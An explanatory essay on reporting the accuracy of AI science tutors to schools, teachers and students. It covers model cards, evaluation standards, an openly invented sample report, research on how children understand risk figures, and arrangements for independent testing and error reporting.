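Schools, teachers and students need different facts about an AI system's accuracy because they make different decisions. A school choosing an AI tutor needs figures it can compare across products. A teacher setting homework needs to know which topics and kinds of question the system gets wrong, to decide which tasks to allow. A 12-year-old reading a reply about the seasons must decide whether to check that one answer. An *accuracy report* is a written statement of a product's tested accuracy and the test conditions. It can serve the school and the teacher, but the student needs something much shorter.

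Few suppliers publish enough for any of these readers. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Opening the Book* scored the public information of more than 100 education technology companies on eight kinds of transparency, including whether they disclose the underlying model and test results. The average score was 4 out of 16. EdReports' *AI in K-12 Instructional Materials* (2026) looked at 10 American suppliers and found that some advertised a new AI feature with evidence gathered on an older product before the feature existed.

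### Model cards and newer reporting standards

The best-known template for such a report is the *model card*. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018, final version 2019) proposed a short document with nine sections, including intended use, evaluation data and caveats. Under this proposal, developers would break results down by groups of people and conditions of use, because an average can hide a model's poor performance for one group. The paper's two examples were a smile detector and a toxic-language detector.

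Developers adopted the easier parts of model cards. *Model Cards Revisited* (2025) found that almost all cards describe intended uses, while fewer discuss limitations or inappropriate uses. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) raises the concern that the cards may suit practitioners and regulators better than the people a model's output affects. A 12-year-old is unlikely to read a card with nine sections.

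More recent proposals focus on test scores. *EvalCards* (2025) argues that outsiders can't verify a score without details such as the prompts and marking criteria. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard from another field, also covers whether the model could use tools during the test. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) adds the uncertainty in comparisons and where to find the current version of the report, which matters for products that change every few weeks.

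### What to include, and how leaving it out misleads

A supplier that built a middle school science tutor on Llama 3.1 8b could use Schroeder and colleagues' published results to truthfully advertise it as "84% accurate", or even "99% accurate" by quoting only the results for engineering design questions. Both figures come from a majority vote of three replies, but a student who asked once would get the right answer about 80% of the time, and less often in the unit on the seasons.

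A report that prevents this needs nine items:

- *Model version and test date.* An undated figure may describe a model that no student uses any more.
- *Source of the questions.* If the questions were public before the supplier's model was trained, the model may have seen the answers, and a high score may show memory more than understanding. Schroeder and colleagues have put their questions online. Anyone can now repeat the test, but it will be a weaker test of models that learn from the web after that date.
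- *Results by subject and grade.* Without them, the teacher of the seasons unit sees 84% and has no reason to be careful.
- *Kinds of question left out.* A teacher who sees a good score on typed questions may let students photograph circuit diagrams, which the test never included.
- *Who marked the answers, and by what rules.* In the experiment on misconceptions, one AI judge failed 14% of the replies and the other under 3%. A supplier that could choose its judge afterwards could choose its error rate.
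- *Number of questions and margin of error.* A tutor with no errors in 50 questions could still have an error rate of 6%.
- *Wrong answers, counted apart from declined ones.* A school that sees only an accuracy figure can't tell a cautious tutor from one that guesses.
- *Calibration.* If the tutor marks some answers as doubtful, the report should show how often marked and unmarked answers were wrong. Otherwise a student may treat every unmarked answer as safe.
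- *Errors found in use.* Students ask things that no test writer thought of, and a test before release can't include those.

For younger students, the reading level of the replies is also worth reporting, since it takes very little computation. On the middle school questions, Granite 3.3 8b's replies averaged just above a ninth-grade reading level, while Gemma 3 27b's averaged a sixth-grade level.

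### A sample report

Fernlight is an invented product, and all the numbers below are invented too.

| Fernlight science tutor | Accuracy report, 1 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Answers science questions in English for students aged 11 to 14 |
| Version | Fernlight 3.2, running on the model Marram 2, without web search |
| Test | 9 to 13 November 2026. One try per question |
| Questions | 1,200, written for this test by 14 science teachers from their own courses and never published |
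| Marking | Two other science teachers marked every reply separately for truth and reasoning. They agreed on 1,152, and a third settled the other 48 |
| Not tested | Spoken questions, worksheets whose parts depend on each other, safety in practical work |
| Tester | The supplier. No outside group has repeated the test |

| Questions | Asked | Right | Wrong | Declined | Likely range for share wrong |
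|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, typed | 250 | 245 | 2 | 3 | 0% to 3% |
| Chemistry, typed | 250 | 240 | 6 | 4 | 1% to 5% |
| Physics, typed | 250 | 241 | 5 | 4 | 1% to 5% |
| Earth and space, typed | 250 | 237 | 7 | 6 | 1% to 6% |
| All typed questions | 1,000 | 963 | 20 | 17 | 1% to 3% |
| Typed, ages 11 to 12 | 500 | 487 | 7 | 6 | 1% to 3% |
| Typed, ages 13 to 14 | 500 | 476 | 13 | 11 | 2% to 4% |
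| Typed, on common misconceptions | 150 | 136 | 9 | 5 | 3% to 11% |
| With a picture | 200 | 172 | 20 | 8 | 7% to 15% |

- *Signs of doubt.* Fernlight put a "check this" mark on 70 of the 983 typed questions it answered. Of the marked answers, 12 were wrong (17%). Of the 913 unmarked answers, 8 were wrong (about 1%).
- *Objections.* When a scripted student objected to 300 right answers, Fernlight changed 12 of them to wrong ones.
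- *In use.* From 16 to 30 November, students asked 41,000 questions, about one in ten with a picture. Teachers marked a random 500 replies and found 14 wrong. Users reported 63 replies, of which 38 were wrong.

A school comparing Fernlight with another tutor would look first at the 20 wrong answers in 1,000 typed questions, and then at the statement that the supplier did the testing. It should give little weight to the differences between subjects. Earth and space has more than three times as many errors as biology, but the ranges overlap, and another 250 questions could reverse the order.

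The last two rows of the table are more useful to a teacher. Nine of the 20 typed errors came from the 150 questions on common misconceptions, so those are the topics to test before a lesson. Homework with circuit diagrams needs a warning or a different tool.

The figures from use also help check the test. If nine tenths of questions are typed, with a 2% error rate, and one tenth have pictures, with a 10% error rate, the overall error rate should be 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 10% = 2.8%. The teachers found 14 errors in 500 replies, which is also 2.8%. The figures in a real report would rarely match this closely, but an 8% error rate in use would suggest that the test was too easy.

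### The student version

> Fernlight gets about 2 in every 100 science questions you type wrong, or about 10 in 100 if the question has a picture. Check its answers to picture questions, and any answer marked "check this", in your textbook or with your teacher. Always ask your teacher about safety in experiments.

This leaves out the margins of error, the marking and the subjects because they wouldn't change what a student does with one answer. It also leaves out the row on misconceptions. Students usually don't know when they hold a misconception, so telling them to "check questions on which you may be mistaken" would rarely help. Instead, the teacher can tell the class which topics involve misconceptions.

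Both rates use "in 100", even though "1 in 10" is shorter than "10 in 100". Some evidence from children supports this choice. In *How should risk be communicated to children*, Ulph, Townsend and Glazebrook (2009) had 106 British children aged 7 to 11 play a game with pictures of three cups. Each cup had a different chance of hiding a ball, and the child chose the cup most likely to hide it. The table shows how many children got all three rounds right with each format.

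| How the chances appeared | Children who got all three right |
|---|---|
| Pie charts | 84% |
| Percentages | 70% |
| Words such as "rarely" | 65% |
| Ratios such as 1:100 | 50% |
| "1 in 10", "1 in 100" | 45% |
| A different format on each cup | 15% |

With "1 in X", a bigger number means a smaller chance, which is easy to get backwards. People did worst when formats were mixed. But the researchers didn't test "2 in 100", and their task of picking the most likely cup differs from deciding whether to open a textbook.

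The case for counts over percentages is strongest when a reader has to combine several facts. Zhu and Gigerenzer (2006), in *Children Can Solve Bayesian Problems*, asked children in Beijing to work out how many of the red-nosed people in a village would lie, given that liars were more likely to have red noses. With percentages, no child in fourth, fifth or sixth grade solved any problem of this type. With counts ("10 out of every 100 people will lie"), the three grades solved 19%, 39% and 53% of them. This comparison exaggerates the advantage of counts, because the children had not yet learned percentages at school. Later experiments by Gigerenzer, Multmeier and colleagues (2021), reported in *Do Children Have Bayesian Intuitions?*, found that seventh-graders solved about two thirds of such problems with counts alone. Fourth-graders solved 50% to 60% with the help of *icon arrays*, pictures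 in which each small symbol stands for one case.

Fernlight's "check this" mark poses the same kind of problem. A supplier could report that 2% of answers are wrong, and that the mark appears on 60% of wrong answers and 6% of right ones. Few readers could work out from this how often a marked answer is wrong. Reporting that 12 of 70 marked answers were wrong would tell them directly.

For a single rate, the choice between counts and percentages seems to matter much less, at least to adults. *Efficacy of Three Numerical Presentation Formats on Lay People's Comprehension*, a randomised trial of health information with 227 participants, found nearly identical understanding of counts, percentages and graphics. A second randomised trial of health information, *Framing the numerical findings of Cochrane plain language summaries*, found no significant difference between percentages and counts. These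 results don't support the claim in *Beyond Fracture Probability* (2026) that counts are consistently easier than percentages. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for people who write decision aids for patients, accepts either format as long as the reader can tell what the number is a share of. "Fernlight is 98% accurate" doesn't meet that condition because it doesn't specify 98% of what.

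The format can still change how big a risk feels. In *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19*, a risk seemed smallest as a percentage, larger as "x out of 100" and largest as "1 in x". People preferred reading how many would survive to reading how many would die, but they may have understood the numbers less well that way. The study recommends giving the bad outcome first, then restating it once as the good one. For a tutor, that would be "about 2 in 100 wrong, so about 98 right".

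Words alone are a poor substitute for a numerical error rate. Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues (2014), in *Words or numbers?*, reviewed ten trials and found that people overestimated the risk of side effects when they read a verbal label instead of a number. If the same holds for chatbots, a student who reads that a tutor with a 2% error rate is "sometimes wrong" could imagine a much higher rate.

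### Whether a good figure makes students careless

The most serious objection to reporting accuracy is that it can make people rely more on a system. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* (2025) cites several studies in which accuracy information had this effect. *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024) describes a task with two options in which people relied more on an AI system after reading any accuracy figure, even 50%, which is no better than guessing.

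The closest experiment with students had a similar result. *The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders* reports a randomised trial in which 155 undergraduates at an American university explained pieces of computer code in plain English and got feedback from a grader built on GPT-4. About half of them read a statement on how the grader worked and saw, beside each question, how accurate it had been on that question and how many student answers that figure was based on. These students rated the grader's accuracy higher than the others did (0.90 compared with 0.59, on a scale from −2 to 2), but they were no more willing to let it grade a real test.

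The researchers wanted students to trust the grader appropriately, and higher trust may have been justified. But they aimed for at least 80% accuracy on at least 20 answers, and a score of 16 out of 20 is consistent with a true accuracy from 58% to 92%. Printing the sample size doesn't help readers who don't know how uncertain a score based on 20 answers is. Since the statement also compared the grader with human markers, the trial can't show how much of the effect came from the numbers.

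"98% accurate" probably shouldn't appear on a student's screen on its own. The instruction on what to check is the more valuable part of the student version, and a rough calculation shows how much carelessness it could offset. For 1,000 homework questions, 100 of them with pictures, Fernlight's figures imply 28 wrong answers: 18 to typed questions and 10 to picture questions. A student who checks every answer to a picture question and every marked typed answer makes about 163 checks and, if a check always reveals the error, finds about 21 of the 28. The same number of random checks would find four or five.

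Students won't follow the advice perfectly. If they do only half of those checks, they still find about 10 errors. To find that many by checking at random, they would have to check 37% of all their answers, which hardly anyone does. The advice could also help very little if students use the tutor for convenience even when they doubt it, as the graduate students Pal and colleagues interviewed did.

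Nobody seems to have tested a message like Fernlight's with school students, or a full accuracy report with teachers. A supplier could run a cheap experiment by showing half its users the student version and the other half a standing notice, then comparing how many planted errors each group reports.

### Other objections

Many teachers will never read the report. *More than Model Documentation* (2023), a study of what teachers want to know about ChatGPT, cites research showing that software documentation is often incomplete, out of date and full of jargon. Keeping the report to one page helps somewhat, but not every teacher needs to read it. One science teacher per school could read it and tell the others which homework to avoid.

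Teachers care about such details when they have time for them. *Practitioner Voices Summit* (Demszky, Mah and Higgins, 2026) describes a summit in June 2025 where 61 American mathematics educators spent two days trying AI tools and wrote more than 200 criteria for judging them. They were hardly typical, since the organisers chose them from over 300 applicants. The same paper notes that administrators usually choose the tools and that teachers have little say, so it would be a mistake to write the report only for buyers. *A Transparency Index Framework for AI in Education* (2022) makes a similar mistake by placing accuracy figures in a tier for "ed-tech experts and enthusiasts", when a teacher deciding whether to allow photographs of worksheets needs those figures just as much.

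A single figure such as "97.6% accurate" can also suggest more precision than the test supports. Ranges and breakdowns mostly prevent this in the teacher's report, as do "about" and a whole number in the student's. Rounding also helps because people understand round numbers more easily than decimals, according to the review *Strategies for communicating scientific evidence on healthcare to managers and the population*.

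Suppliers could choose easy questions, and a list of sources won't always reveal this, because science teachers can write easy questions too. A better safeguard is to give the same test to a weak, freely available model and print its score beside the product's. If Llama 3.1 8b gets 96% and the product gets 98%, the test was too easy to show much. A Llama score of 75% would show that the product can answer many questions that a weak model gets wrong.

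New model versions usually arrive within weeks, according to a reporting checklist for software research cited in *Frontier Lag* (2026). An accuracy report should therefore expire when the model changes, and the product should link to the current one. The smaller the decline a school wants to detect, the more questions the next test needs. Suppose Fernlight's error rate on typed questions doubled from 2% to 4%. With 1,000 questions, the supplier would expect about 40 errors instead of 20. If it treated 30 or more errors as a sign of decline, it would catch the doubling about 95% of the time and wrongly flag about one unchanged version in 50. With only 300 questions and a threshold of 12 or more errors, it would miss the doubling almost half of the time.

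### Self-reporting and independent testing

A supplier knows its product best and has the students' real questions, but it also benefits from a good result. It can run three tests and publish only the best result without anyone outside knowing.

An outside tester removes that temptation and can put the same questions to every product, which schools need in order to compare tutors. But outside tests of accuracy hardly exist yet. EdReports examined 10 suppliers, and two named an independent evaluator for their AI feature. One had a certificate for bias and transparency, and the other had a rating of learning quality.

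The organisations that assess these products mostly look at things other than accuracy. Digital Promise's *Responsibly Designed AI Certified Products* lists tools that passed a review of bias, data transparency, the labelling of AI content and teachers' control over it. Common Sense Media had rated more than 2,800 education products for their learning potential, but according to EdReports it paused those reviews in January 2026 to concentrate on risks to children. Its *AI Risk Assessments*, which cover 22 systems so far, include whether a product does what its maker claims as one of eight principles. UNICEF's *EdTech for Good Framework 2.0* shows that larger numbers are possible, with more than 1,000 tools assessed using the framework since November 2024, but assessing a tool against a framework is different from marking 1,200 science answers.

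Marking is the main cost of testing. If two teachers each spend two minutes on every reply, Fernlight's test takes 80 hours. Google could easily afford this, but the Council of Europe reports that just under 70% of education technology suppliers in the wider European region are micro-organisations. Requiring each of them to pay for a full outside test after every update would drive some out of business or discourage them from updating, leaving students with older, less accurate models.

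Dividing the work seems more practical. An outside body would write the questions, keep them secret and replace some every year. Exam boards are obvious candidates, because they already write secure science questions and train people to mark them. A university group or an education ministry could also do it. The body would test each product in full once a year through an ordinary student account, so that the supplier couldn't substitute a better model.

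After each update in between, the supplier would run its own test and publish the result. Software could pick out the replies whose content had changed, and teachers would mark only those and a sample of the rest. If a tenth of the replies needed marking, the work would fall from 80 hours to eight. The outside body could repeat a few of these tests without warning. If a supplier reported an error rate of 2% and the outside body found 6%, the supplier would have to explain the difference.

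### Reporting errors

The Learning Agency's *Guidelines for the Safe and Responsible Use of AI in Ed Tech* (2026) recommend that developers track problems while a tool is in use and respond quickly. Developers could start with a button beside each reply for reporting wrong answers. The button should save the question, the reply and the model version automatically, because a 12-year-old won't type them out and the same question may get a different reply later. Teachers need the button too, since they will often be the first to notice the mistake, days later in a student's written work.

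User reports can't be used to estimate the error rate. Li's learners reported only about 15% of the errors, even with a small bonus for doing so, and Fernlight's invented users get no bonus. An error rate of 2.8% across 41,000 questions means about 1,150 wrong answers, of which users correctly reported 38, or about 3%. A supplier that printed "only 38 confirmed errors in 41,000 answers" would imply an error rate of about 0.1%. The random sample of 500 replies avoids this underestimate, and under England's standards, products for learners are already expected to keep the logs that such a sample needs.

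Error reports are good for finding particular mistakes. If three students in different schools report the same explanation of winter, the supplier has probably found an error that the model repeats, and can search the logs for everyone else who received it. Those students and their teachers should get a correction, since a student who has learned the wrong explanation has no reason to ask again. The supplier should add the question to its own test for the next version. It should also publish a list of confirmed errors by topic, with dates, which a teacher could read in two minutes before starting a unit on the seasons.
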